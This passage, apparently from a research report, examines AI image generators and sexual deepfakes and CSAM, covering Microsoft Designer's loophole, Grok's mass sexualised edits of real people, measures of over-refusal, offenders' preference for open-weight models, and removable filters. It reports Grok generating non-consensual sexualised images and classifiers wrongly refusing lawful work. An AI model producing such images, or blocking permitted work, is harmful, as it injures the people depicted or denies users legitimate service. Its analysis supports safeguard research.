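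Developers are also at a disadvantage in blocking child abuse imagery. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, pointed out in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that offenders will try everything to get past the guardrails, while the law bans developers from testing them the same way.

### The Taylor Swift pictures

In January 2024, Microsoft closed a loophole in its image generator, Designer, after sexually explicit AI-made pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. One post drew more than 47 million views before its removal. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced the pictures to online groups whose members were using Designer to make sexual images of celebrities.

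Microsoft then added protections to Designer, including stronger filtering of text prompts, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Curto News' *Microsoft Fixes flaw that led to the creation of pornographic deepfakes* reported that the company said it could not establish whether Designer had made these pictures. Microsoft also said that its code of conduct forbade such images and that people who kept trying to make them might lose access.

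Neowin's *Designer ai* coverage reports that a Microsoft employee kept warning after the repair that the guardrails did not work, and that the company then blocked more prompts. Blocking particular wordings helps against people who copy a known trick, but each new block deals with something users have already discovered. It also does nothing about images that have left the service, such as those of Swift, which people kept reposting on X and other sites.

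X temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name. It restored them on the Monday after the pictures spread and promised to stay vigilant, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The block made the fakes harder to find, but it also stopped fans from looking up concerts and readers from finding news about the abuse.

### The cost of refusing too much

A service could reduce its failure rate to zero by refusing every request. OpenAI's test would not show that harmless requests were being refused, because every prompt in it was an attempt to get a forbidden picture. Measuring excessive caution requires harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones.

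*OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, contains 4,600 such requests and 1,785 unsafe ones, in nine categories. It found a strong trade-off across models between avoiding harmful content and accepting harmless prompts. Like OpenAI's test, the benchmark consists of deliberately awkward cases, so it shows which models are more cautious but not how often they mistakenly refuse ordinary users.

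People whose work involves bodies are the most likely to have a legitimate request refused. A painter may want a reference for a reclining nude, a nurse a leaflet on checking for breast cancer, and a teacher a diagram for a lesson on puberty. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), OpenAI's written guidance bars erotica but exempts certain educational, historical, artistic and news contexts. However, a classifier that scores only the picture cannot take context into account, and a user can lie about it.

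There is little evidence of how often guardrails block legitimate work in art, medicine and education. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone in the lingerie trade wrote that Google's image generator had suddenly begun to refuse ordinary product pictures, after months of saving the business much of the cost of photo shoots. One seller's account can't show how common the problem is, but it does show that a filter change can disrupt lawful work overnight.

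In a hypothetical example, a service receives 100,000 harmless requests that involve bodies and 1,000 forbidden ones. A lenient threshold stops 90 per cent of the forbidden requests and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the harmless ones, so it lets through 100 forbidden pictures and refuses 1,000 harmless requests. A strict threshold stops 98 per cent and wrongly refuses 5 per cent, so it lets through only 20 forbidden pictures but refuses 5,000 harmless requests. For each additional forbidden picture it stops, the strict threshold wrongly refuses 50 more harmless requests.

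Whether that trade-off is justified depends on the picture. Irritating 50 users is justified to prevent a fake nude of a schoolgirl, because most of them can reword the request or find a drawing elsewhere, while she may never get every copy removed. Irritating that many to block a nude of an invented adult is far out of proportion, because the picture harms nobody in particular. A single threshold for "sexual content" would treat the two alike. The developer who asked about short skirts had the more sensible idea of allowing no sexual content involving minors and being more tolerant of other sexual material. A service can also be stricter about edits to uploaded photographs than about pictures of invented people.

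Better classifiers can ease the trade-off. For example, OpenAI estimates that its new CSAM classifier finds about as many abusive images with roughly half as many flags.

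## What happened when Grok allowed sexualised edits of real people?

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have all tried to block fake sexual pictures and sometimes failed. In the winter of 2025–26 another closed service, the chatbot Grok, produced them on a far larger scale, largely because its owner had done much less to stop it. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns the social network X, where Grok answers users in public. Closed weights allow an owner to install every guardrail described above, as xAI could have done, but the owner still has to build them and keep them switched on.

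### The permissive turn of 2025

In spring 2025, xAI asked the employees who helped shape Grok's answers to sign a waiver accepting that their work would expose them to sexual and other disturbing material. The waiver alarmed some of them, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, which is based partly on a copy of it. According to heise online's summary of the same investigation, *Sexualized deepfakes from Grok possibly calculated*, security teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. Insiders said xAI's own safety team had two or three members for most of the year, while OpenAI and other competitors each employed several dozen people on such work. xAI has not published its own staffing figures.

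The company also had public warnings. By May 2025, people on X were getting Grok to undress women in photographs. That summer xAI introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). By winter, people were using that feature to do the same.

### The flood

In late December, Musk announced a feature that let X users edit pictures on the site with one click. Users could also reply to someone's photo, tag Grok and describe a change, and Grok would post the edited picture in the thread. Many users asked Grok to undress women in photos, and some asked it to undress children. Interest rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December.

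Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, New York Times, 2026).

On 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying users. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. On 14 January X announced that nobody, paying or not, could use the account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The Philippines blocked Grok anyway on 16 January. The Philippines restored access on 21 January, Malaysia on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February.

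### How many pictures, and of what?

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The Center, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of an AI tool, it classed 12,995 of them (65 per cent) as sexualised, which implies about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of people who were clearly under 18, which scales up to about 23,000.

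Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X. Sampling error is small for the larger figure, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2.97 to 3.03 million. It is proportionally greater for the images of children, where the interval is about 19,000 to 28,000. These intervals cover only sampling error, and mistakes in classifying the images could add to it.

The Center's estimate of 3 million sexualised pictures counts any photorealistic image of a person in a sexual pose or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. An ordinary beach picture would therefore qualify. The researchers did not look at the prompts or the original photographs, so they could not tell whether the person was real, whether she had agreed, or whether the original was already sexualised. The number of non-consensual pictures among the 3 million is therefore unknown.

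It is also unclear how many were illegal. Grok usually refused to generate nudity but complied with requests for revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Whether a fake bikini picture of an adult breaks the law depends on the country. In 2026, Canadian members of parliament amended a bill to cover "nearly nude" images as well.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, refers to at least 23,000 CSAM images, but the Center's figure is an estimate rather than a minimum, and it covers sexualised images of children, a broader category than CSAM. Some of these images may well be CSAM in law. We cannot tell how many from the Center's study, because its researchers took steps to avoid viewing such material.

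Musk and the Center were already opponents, because he had sued it in 2023 over an earlier study of X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Separate counts by others are therefore useful. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41 per cent of Grok's images were sexualised pictures of women. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed the images that Grok posted during 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

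| | Period | What was counted | Estimated total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised photorealistic people of any age or sex | 3.0 million | 11,400 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" pictures | 160,000 | 6,700 |

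Oh's rate is the lowest of the three, though it still amounts to more than a million images a week. Her 24 hours fall within both of the longer periods, but that day may have been quieter than average. The researchers also counted different kinds of picture.

Oh also compared Grok with the other leading websites for such pictures. TechSpot gives their combined average as 79 an hour, about one eighty-fifth of Grok's. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because nudify tools can deliver pictures privately, where researchers can't count them. But public posting made Grok's pictures worse for the people in them, since strangers and acquaintances could see them immediately.

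### Why it was so easy

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* describes the steps it used to take to make and publish a fake nude. The offender had to find a suitable tool, obtain and upload a photograph of the victim, generate the picture in private, and then publish it elsewhere. Each step took some effort, and he could lose interest or have second thoughts before publishing the picture.

On X, a user could do all of this with one short reply. Grok was built into the site, the photograph was often already in the thread, and Grok published the result automatically. Users needed no technical skill and, until the January limit, did not have to pay. Other users could see from the results that such requests worked, and could copy them.

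A woman could not protect herself by staying off X. Riana Pfefferkorn pointed out on PBS that other people can post pictures of someone who has no account, or of that person's child.

### What the company could change, and what it left open

Central control made a quick response possible. The January limit on free users significantly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. A week later, X changed the rules for everyone who used the Grok account, and nobody had to install anything. Governments could also apply pressure by blocking the service. Malaysia lifted its block after X added safety measures, and the Philippines lifted its own after xAI promised to remove certain tools. No developer or government could have withdrawn an open-weight model from people's home computers.

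The effect of the blocks alone is hard to judge because regulators elsewhere were already investigating and X announced its main restriction before the Philippines acted.

The company only partly used its control over Grok. At first, non-paying users could still edit pictures with the separate edit button and on Grok's website and app. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X says it will sort of crack down*, the rules of 14 January differed between requests that tagged the Grok account and requests made in the Grok tab on X. The rules did not cover the app or website, where people could still make sexual content in private.

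After X announced the new rules, Guardian reporters tested the separate image generator, Grok Imagine. They uploaded photographs of clothed women and asked it to put them in bikinis. According to LBC, the generator complied and also made short videos that went further than the request. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, also found that people could still make sexualised images with Grok after 14 January. Content from Grok's website and app may have been worse than the pictures that drew attention on X. AI Forensics had earlier examined about 800 pieces of content recovered from the website and app, and judged that almost a tenth showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity. The sample was not random, so it is weak evidence of how common such content was.

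In the most revealing test, described in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine Reuters journalists gave Grok photographs and told it that the people shown had not consented or were especially vulnerable. In the first round, in mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts (82 per cent), according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*. The journalists chose these prompts, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary use. But a filter usually cannot tell from a photograph whether the person consented, and here the users had told Grok that the person had not.

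Reuters tried similar requests on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused, according to dev.ua. Meta lets people download Llama's weights, while Grok's image generator was available only through its owner's services. The difference in these tests therefore came from how each company had set up its system, although someone who downloads a model can then remove its safeguards.

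### What remained on X in the spring

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* has the best evidence on what happened after the restrictions. Its researchers collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. A model flagged 2,643 of these as requests for sexualised pictures of real people that Grok had fulfilled. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the conversations analysed. The share is 2.94 per cent without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the photograph.

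The difference between this 3 per cent and the 65 per cent of early January does not show that the restrictions worked, because the two figures measure different things. The spring study counted only cases in which somebody asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and got one, while the Center counted every swimsuit, including those on invented people. The researchers had no comparable data from before the restrictions and do not claim to know whether the abuse had declined. They found that it continued throughout the five weeks, despite a rule that was supposed to prevent much of it.

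Part of the reason may be that the rule was too narrow. In the confirmed cases, users mostly asked for gradual changes to clothing, and only 5.2 per cent of these cases involved a change into swimwear. A filter that looks only for nudity or swimwear will miss many of the gradual ones.

The 1,526 cases of abuse came from 839 accounts, and the nine most active accounts produced 20.3 per cent of the cases, or about 310 pictures. If X had closed each of those nine accounts after its fifth confirmed picture, roughly 265 pictures in the sample would not have appeared. Some of these users would have opened new accounts, but by then they would have had to pay for a new subscription each time. They had made their requests in public, so X did not need to search private messages to find them.

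### xAI's account

In its first official response, in early January, X put the responsibility on users. It said it removed illegal content and permanently suspended accounts, and that people who prompted Grok to make such content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* notes that the statement contained no apology for how Grok worked. Many people had by then seen an apology, but Grok had generated it at a user's request, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) explains, and a chatbot's text is not evidence of what its maker believes or plans to do.

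On 14 January Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. The Center's estimate covered swimwear and underwear as well as sexual poses, so his statement neither contradicts nor answers it. When journalists asked for comment, xAI often sent an automatic reply accusing the "legacy media" of lying. In July the company sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026).

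People who request such pictures are responsible for doing so, and action against them belongs in a commercial guardrail. But it is not enough, because xAI's software generated the pictures and Grok's own account published them. A company that acts only against users steps in after the victim has been harmed.

### The end of 2026

In March xAI also limited image generation in its app and on its website to paying subscribers. Payment discourages casual users and can help identify offenders, but it does not stop subscribers from making these images. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). By then xAI had been bought by SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, which put the legal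 risks connected with Grok at more than 460 million euros in its stock market flotation papers.

AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that several American states have since sued Musk's companies, and that two of them allege the companies avoided safeguards when they designed Grok. In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, and Ofcom had not decided whether X had failed to protect people from illegal content.

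The European Commission had not decided its own case by 3 December. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports so far had assessed Grok. In one, X classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

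## What shows that offenders prefer open-weight models?

Child protection specialists think that offenders who make CSAM work mainly with models they have downloaded. *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), calls open-source systems their "tool of choice". Closed models are also misused, and people made sexual images of others with Grok on a huge scale when its weights were closed. The best evidence that CSAM offenders prefer downloaded models comes from forums where they talk to one another. The large numbers reported in newspapers are much weaker evidence, because hardly any are broken down by tool.

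### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

The IWF is one of the few organisations that may lawfully search for CSAM. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 in 2024. The IWF reports this as a rise of 26,385 per cent, which is so large mostly because realistic AI video of this kind barely existed a year earlier.

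The number of still images fell by about a third in 2025. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025. Subtracting the 2025 figure leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them stills, compared with 4,586 stills in 2025. Analysts believe that some offenders moved from stills to video as the tools became available, although the IWF doesn't record this. The IWF then found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

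The IWF warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The 8,029 items came from only 491 reports, so a few large collections can change a year's figure. Ó Ciardha and colleagues recount that the IWF found more than 20,000 suspected AI-made explicit images on one forum in a single month of 2023, though many were not illegal. The count also misses a growing share of fakes, because analysts record an item as AI-made only if its source or metadata indicates this. Offenders also exchange material through encrypted channels that the IWF cannot see.

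None of these totals is broken down by the model that made the pictures, so the link to open-weight models rests on other observations, such as timing. Several open video models came out in 2025, and the IWF's analysts saw offenders start using them immediately. The IWF says only that this may have contributed to the rise in videos. That caution is right, because closed video generators also improved that year.

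The files that offenders exchange are better evidence. In December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models on one forum, many trained to reproduce the appearance of particular children. Adapters like these work only when loaded into a base model, so people who collect them are almost certainly running open-weight models. Some threads about sharing such models have tens of thousands of views.

However, a forum for swapping models will naturally attract people who use them. The IWF's observations show that open-weight models are the normal tool in these communities, but not what share of all offenders belong to such communities.

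### What NCMEC's reports are about

The other familiar numbers come from NCMEC, the American clearing house. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. A total for 2023 and 2024 that is very different from 71,700 is probably a count of something else, such as files or only some kinds of report. NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that sent them in had labelled only about 11,000.

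A report "connected with generative AI" need not involve an AI-made picture at all. NCMEC divides the 2025 reports as follows.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possible CSAM in training data, from Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
| CSAM in training data, from other companies | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file and typing a prompt to try to make CSAM | over 30,000 |
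| Users applying AI to a CSAM file without a typed prompt | over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | over 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | over 133,000 |

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains how the public came to misread the number of reports involving AI. NCMEC's reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for quite different reasons. In the first half of 2025, companies ticked it on 485,000 reports. Amazon filed 380,000 of these, which came from checks on its own training data. Newspapers and politicians took the total as evidence of a flood of AI-made abuse images.

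In January 2026 Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Its software had compared training data with hashes of known CSAM, using a deliberately loose threshold that produced many false positives, so some reports involved no abuse material. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, called the volume "really an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Police could do nothing with the reports, because they included neither the files nor details of where Amazon had found them. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024.

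The figure for 2024 may have a similar problem. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports that year. If it ticked the same box on all of them, they make up 46 per cent of the 67,000, and the rise in everyone else's reports since 2023 is much smaller than it looks.

Other companies found far less child sexual abuse material in their training data. MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material* quotes an NCMEC official as saying that they made "a handful of reports" about it. NCMEC later put the number above 12,000, about one per cent of Amazon's. OpenAI came second to Amazon in the first half of 2025, with about 75,000 AI-related reports of all kinds. Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft also file reports.

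Excluding training data, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders who possessed AI-made CSAM, generated it or tried to generate it. This total combines three rows of the table, and four fifths of it concerns people who applied AI to an abuse file without typing a prompt. Only about 7,000 reports, or 0.5% of the 1.5 million, concern users who demonstrably generated or possessed AI-made material.

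These figures can't show that offenders prefer open-weight models. Companies file more than 99 per cent of all CyberTipline reports, and they can report only what happens on their own systems. Nobody files a report when an offender runs a model at home, unless he later uploads the result. If every offender switched from ChatGPT to a downloaded model, the number of reports would probably fall.

### Which video models people use for explicit material

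In December 2025, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues tried to measure use more directly in *Video Deepfake Abuse*. They identified ten families of open-weight video generators, each with more than 10,000 downloads in a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. They then searched for each family on Reddit, a large discussion site, where they compared three communities for ordinary AI pictures with three for explicit ones. They also searched an archive of models from Civitai, a hosting site popular for explicit models.

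They divided each model family's share of the explicit results by its share of the ordinary ones. A ratio above 1 means that the family is more prominent in explicit use than in ordinary use. Wan 2.x, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, had 40.1 per cent of the explicit results on Reddit and 15.8 per cent of the ordinary ones, a ratio of 2.54. The table gives each family's share of the explicit results, with the ratio in brackets.

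| Model family | Discussion on Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40.1% (2.54) | 62.0% (1.50) | 94.1% (1.04) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% (1.90) | 7.8% (0.89) | no figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% (0.70) | 15.9% (0.67) | 4.9% (1.48) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% (0.04) | 5.9% (2.33) | 1.0% (0.17) |

Wan 2.x and Stable Video Diffusion together account for 86 per cent of the explicit hits on Reddit, and Wan 2.x alone accounts for 94 per cent of the explicit videos on Civitai. A handful of developers could therefore make a large difference to prevention.

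The evidence is less clear for Kamachee and colleagues' conclusion that all four families are disproportionately explicit. Only Wan 2.x has a ratio above 1 on every measure. The other three exceed 1 on one measure each, and LTX-Video scores 2.33 on one and 0.04 on another. Wan 2.x accounts for 94 per cent of the explicit videos on Civitai but also 91 per cent of the ordinary ones, so people may use it for explicit videos simply because they use it for videos of all kinds.

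A bigger difficulty is that the searches didn't look for NCII, because doing so would have raised ethical and legal problems. Kamachee and colleagues instead assumed that a model's use for explicit content in general is a fair guide to its use for NCII. They acknowledge that some explicit videos are cartoons, but they saw no sign that this distorted the comparison. Lawful use seems a more serious problem, because someone who makes pornography about invented adults also needs a model that doesn't refuse. A model could therefore be popular for explicit material without being especially popular with abusers. The assumption is reasonable for deciding which models deserve attention, but not for estimating the number of offenders.

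A comparison of ten open models also cannot show that people prefer open models to closed ones. The only closed generator in the study is Grok Imagine, whose owner had chosen to allow explicit video. Kamachee and colleagues ran the Reddit searches for it in November 2025, before the flood of edited pictures on X. Grok accounted for 12.7 per cent of the explicit discussion, and its ratio of explicit to ordinary hits was 0.58. They contrast this ratio with 1.39 for Wan 2.x and 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion.

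These last two ratios are each about 55 per cent of the corresponding figures in the table, which would happen if the Grok comparison uses raw counts and the table uses shares. In that case, Grok would score about 1.06 on the table's scale, below the two leading open models but above the other eight. A closed generator with permissive rules was therefore more prominent in explicit discussion than most open ones. At least among people who discuss such videos on Reddit, the owner's rules seem to matter as much as whether the weights are open.

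### More than 500 models

Child-safety researcher Rebecca Portnoff told Bloomberg that offenders are using more than 500 open models to make CSAM, compared with fewer than a dozen two years earlier. *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (Tangermann, 2026) repeats this figure, along with the mistaken claim that NCMEC's 1.5 million reports were all of AI-generated material.

Portnoff's figure shows that offenders now have many more models to choose from. If a developer withdrew one, they would still have hundreds of others. But the figure doesn't measure how many offenders use these models or how many images they make. Developers released many more open models over those two years, so the choice would have grown even if the number of offenders had stayed the same. The total also depends on what counts as a separate model. The IWF found 202 on a single forum by counting individual customised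 files, and a count of base models alone would be far smaller.

### Why an offender would choose one

The most obvious attraction of a model on one's own computer is that the user can remove its filter, so it need not refuse anything. The IWF lists unrestricted prompting among offenders' reasons for their choice, and it quotes a forum user delighted by how "uncensored" a new model was. But a permissive closed service offers some of the same freedom. Someone who wanted only to avoid refusals would use whichever model had the loosest rules, and in January 2026 many people turned to Grok.

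The forum users whom the IWF monitors were largely unwilling to use Grok for CSAM, because they thought that doing so on a major public service could get them identified and arrested. Some forums advise members against using any model that runs on a company's servers, and ban anyone who tries to make CSAM with one. Users mention surveillance, stored data and the risk that someone could trace their activity.

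The offenders' messages to one another are the strongest evidence in this debate, because the writers had no reason to impress a court or a researcher. They chose open models even though these are usually several months behind the best commercial ones. Most also stayed away from Grok in January, when its restrictions were loose, which suggests that they cared more about being watched than about refusals. One user shared 16 images that he said came from Grok Imagine. The IWF judged three of them illegal but could not verify their source.

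Ó Ciardha and colleagues apply "lawless space theory", which holds that sexual offending online becomes more likely where people feel anonymous and expect no enforcement. Using a model offline fits that description well. Portnoff says that it gives offenders "a perceived sense of safety", but it hides only the making of a picture, and an offender who shares or sells the picture can still be caught. In February 2025, police in 19 countries carried out Operation Cumberland against a group that distributed fully AI-generated CSAM. They identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 people.

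Open-weight models also let an offender choose his victim. The models on the forum in December 2025 included likenesses of known abuse victims, child actors, influencers and young sports stars. In 2024 the IWF found one offender sharing links to custom models of 128 victims, and its analysts believe he is still active. A separate investigation, described by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, confirmed that offenders had used open-source programs and adapters with the faces of at least 18 real children and teenagers.

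A commercial image service does not let its customers load an adapter of this kind, but the advantage this gives open-weight models may be shrinking. The IWF reports that some newer models can produce a convincing likeness from one reference picture, with no extra training. Any service that edits uploaded photographs has a similar ability, and only its guardrails prevent the same abuse.

A person who runs an open-weight model at home also has no account to lose. There is little direct evidence that this matters to offenders, though it plausibly does. The forum users the IWF describes worry about arrest, not about losing a subscription. OpenAI has found banned users opening new accounts, which suggests some regard a ban as only a nuisance.

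Sharing NCII of adults has become riskier, which may give people who make it another reason to work in private. In May 2026 a large forum closed its board for requests for NCII, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which also makes publishing NCII a crime, began requiring American platforms to remove it. Open Measures (2026), a company that tracks harmful content online, then examined the forum's technology board and found that users had circulated dozens of guides to generating images, many with instructions for working offline. The guides rarely mentioned NCII, but people who wanted to make it regularly replied to them.

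Open Measures found more than 36,000 posts about AI image-making between 20 May and 8 September, or about 320 a day. Discussion grew in late June and peaked in early August. Open Measures interprets this growth partly as a move towards making pictures privately while the penalties for sharing them increase. The closure of the board is an equally good explanation, because its users needed somewhere else to post. The two changes came in the same month, so their effects are hard to separate. The posts also covered harmless uses, and the guides listed commercial tools as well as open ones.

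### Nudify tools bring open models to people without skill

All of this evidence is about people willing to install software and learn to use it, but many of those who make fake nudes are schoolchildren. In one Spanish case, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and 11 boys had made or circulated the pictures. More than 80 per cent of the people South Korean police arrested over a 2024 wave of deepfakes were teenagers. In a British survey that the IWF cites, 12 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their own age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others.

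Most of these teenagers have probably never heard of model weights, but many nudify tools run on open models. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which someone fine-tunes a general-purpose model on explicit pictures and uploads the new version to a hosting site, and an operator then offers that version through a simple website or app.

Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, found that 34 providers of synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Nudify apps and bots can now turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual video, according to the Internet Watch Foundation. Altered pictures, including those made with AI or nudify apps, account for 21 per cent of the reports that children in Britain make through Report Remove, a service that helps them get sexual images of themselves taken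 down.

The operator of a nudify tool chooses the model, and the customer chooses only the website. To use the site, the customer hands a photograph, and often a payment, to a stranger. The cautious forum users do the opposite, so the wish to avoid being watched can't explain the customer's behaviour. An open-weight model suits the operator because no company can cut off his access when it discovers what he is selling.

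The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime says offenders can make child abuse material the same way, by using open models to build apps that undress people in photographs or make adults look like children. It gives no figure for how many nudify tools work this way. The platform that police found in Operation Cumberland sold finished AI-made CSAM, rather than an app, to buyers who could not have produced it themselves.

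### What would count against the claim

Commercial services catch many offenders, which one might not expect if offenders overwhelmingly preferred open-weight models. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC between January and June 2026, about two thirds more than in the same period of 2025. The number of offenders is lower, because OpenAI may file several reports about one person or one picture. Many of the reports presumably concern uploads of existing CSAM, not attempts to generate it. Even so, a great many people evidently try to upload or generate CSAM on a service that monitors its users.

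These numbers are a poor guide to what offenders prefer, because companies can see what happens on their own services, but nobody can easily see what happens on a home computer. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 offenders use a commercial service and 1,000 run a model at home. If the company detects half of the first group and police find 2 per cent of the second, the records will show 25 times as many commercial users as home users (500 against 20), even though the groups are the same size. The IWF's forum research is biased in the other direction, because it concentrates on places where experienced users of open models gather.

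Individual cases give mixed evidence. In an American prosecution described by Stanford CIS, police alleged that a man had made photorealistic images of minors with Stable Diffusion and add-ons from other users. Hugh Nelson, convicted in Britain in 2024, used a 3D graphics program with an AI function to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images. He sold some and gave others away. His tool doesn't fit neatly into either category, open-weight model or online service.

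Better evidence would come from the computers of offenders whom police found by other means, such as a victim's complaint. Investigators could record every tool each person had used, including commercial services they had abandoned. If most of the AI-made material on those computers came from commercial services, the IWF's description of open models as the "tool of choice" would be wrong for offenders in general, even if it held for the forums. The records would also show whether people start on commercial services and move to open models after a refusal or a ban. In that case, stronger commercial guardrails would stop some offenders but send the most determined ones to tools that no company can monitor.

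## Why do safeguards fail once the weights are released, and can that change?

OpenAI and Stability AI released image generators four months apart in 2022. OpenAI ran DALL-E 2 only on its own computers, while Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion 1. They chose different safeguards and got very different results.

### Two releases in 2022

OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 in April with many of the safeguards that ChatGPT's image generator has today. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the company reported filtering explicit pictures out of the training data and asking outside experts to attack the model. Users had to verify an email address and state what they wanted the service for. Filters blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, a separate check screened the finished pictures, and OpenAI suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later still got the model to produce some explicit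 pictures, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 successfully, on any scale, to make NCII of particular people.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1 in August with a licence, a user agreement and a classifier that blocked explicit pictures. The classifier was separate from the weights, so users could switch it off. The company had beta-tested the model, but apparently without checking whether people could use it to make NCII. Early abuse mostly targeted celebrities. In September researchers published a way to teach a model someone's appearance from three to five photographs, which put anyone with a few pictures online at risk. Altered versions of Stable Diffusion 1 became effective tools for making NCII. ActiveFence, an online safety company, found that discussion threads about making NCII of private individuals rose by 400 per cent between 2022 and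 2023.

This comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to releasing the weights. Stable Diffusion 1 was also trained on data containing a lot of pornography, while OpenAI had tried to filter its data. Misuse of DALL-E 2 would also have been harder for outsiders to see. Closed weights also don't protect people if the owner leaves the guardrails off, as later happened with Grok.

The open weights limited how Stability AI could respond. It filtered adult content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, but people could keep using the old version.

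### What stays behind on the company's computers

Most of the guardrails in a commercial service are programs and people around the model. A download of the weights includes none of them.

| Safeguard | On the company's service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Limits what the model learns | Still works, until someone trains the model further |
| Unlearning | Suppresses something the model has learned | Still works, until someone trains the model further |
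| Checks on prompts and pictures | The company runs them on every request | Run only if the user wants them |
| Accounts, bans and reports to NCMEC | Apply to every user | Do not exist |
| Corrections after release | Reach everyone at once | Reach only people who choose to install them |

A developer can include a picture filter in the same download as the model, as Stability AI did. The filter checks each finished picture and controls whether the program shows it, but the model can generate pictures without the filter. Anyone who controls the program can therefore remove the filter without changing the model, as *PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out.

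Such a filter is still worth including, because many people who download an image generator don't want to see nudity, and a filter that is on by default works for them. The other missing layers are lost permanently only when the person running the model doesn't want them. A company that runs an open-weight model for customers can rebuild most of them. The model host fal, for example, has tested OpenAI's CSAM classifier.

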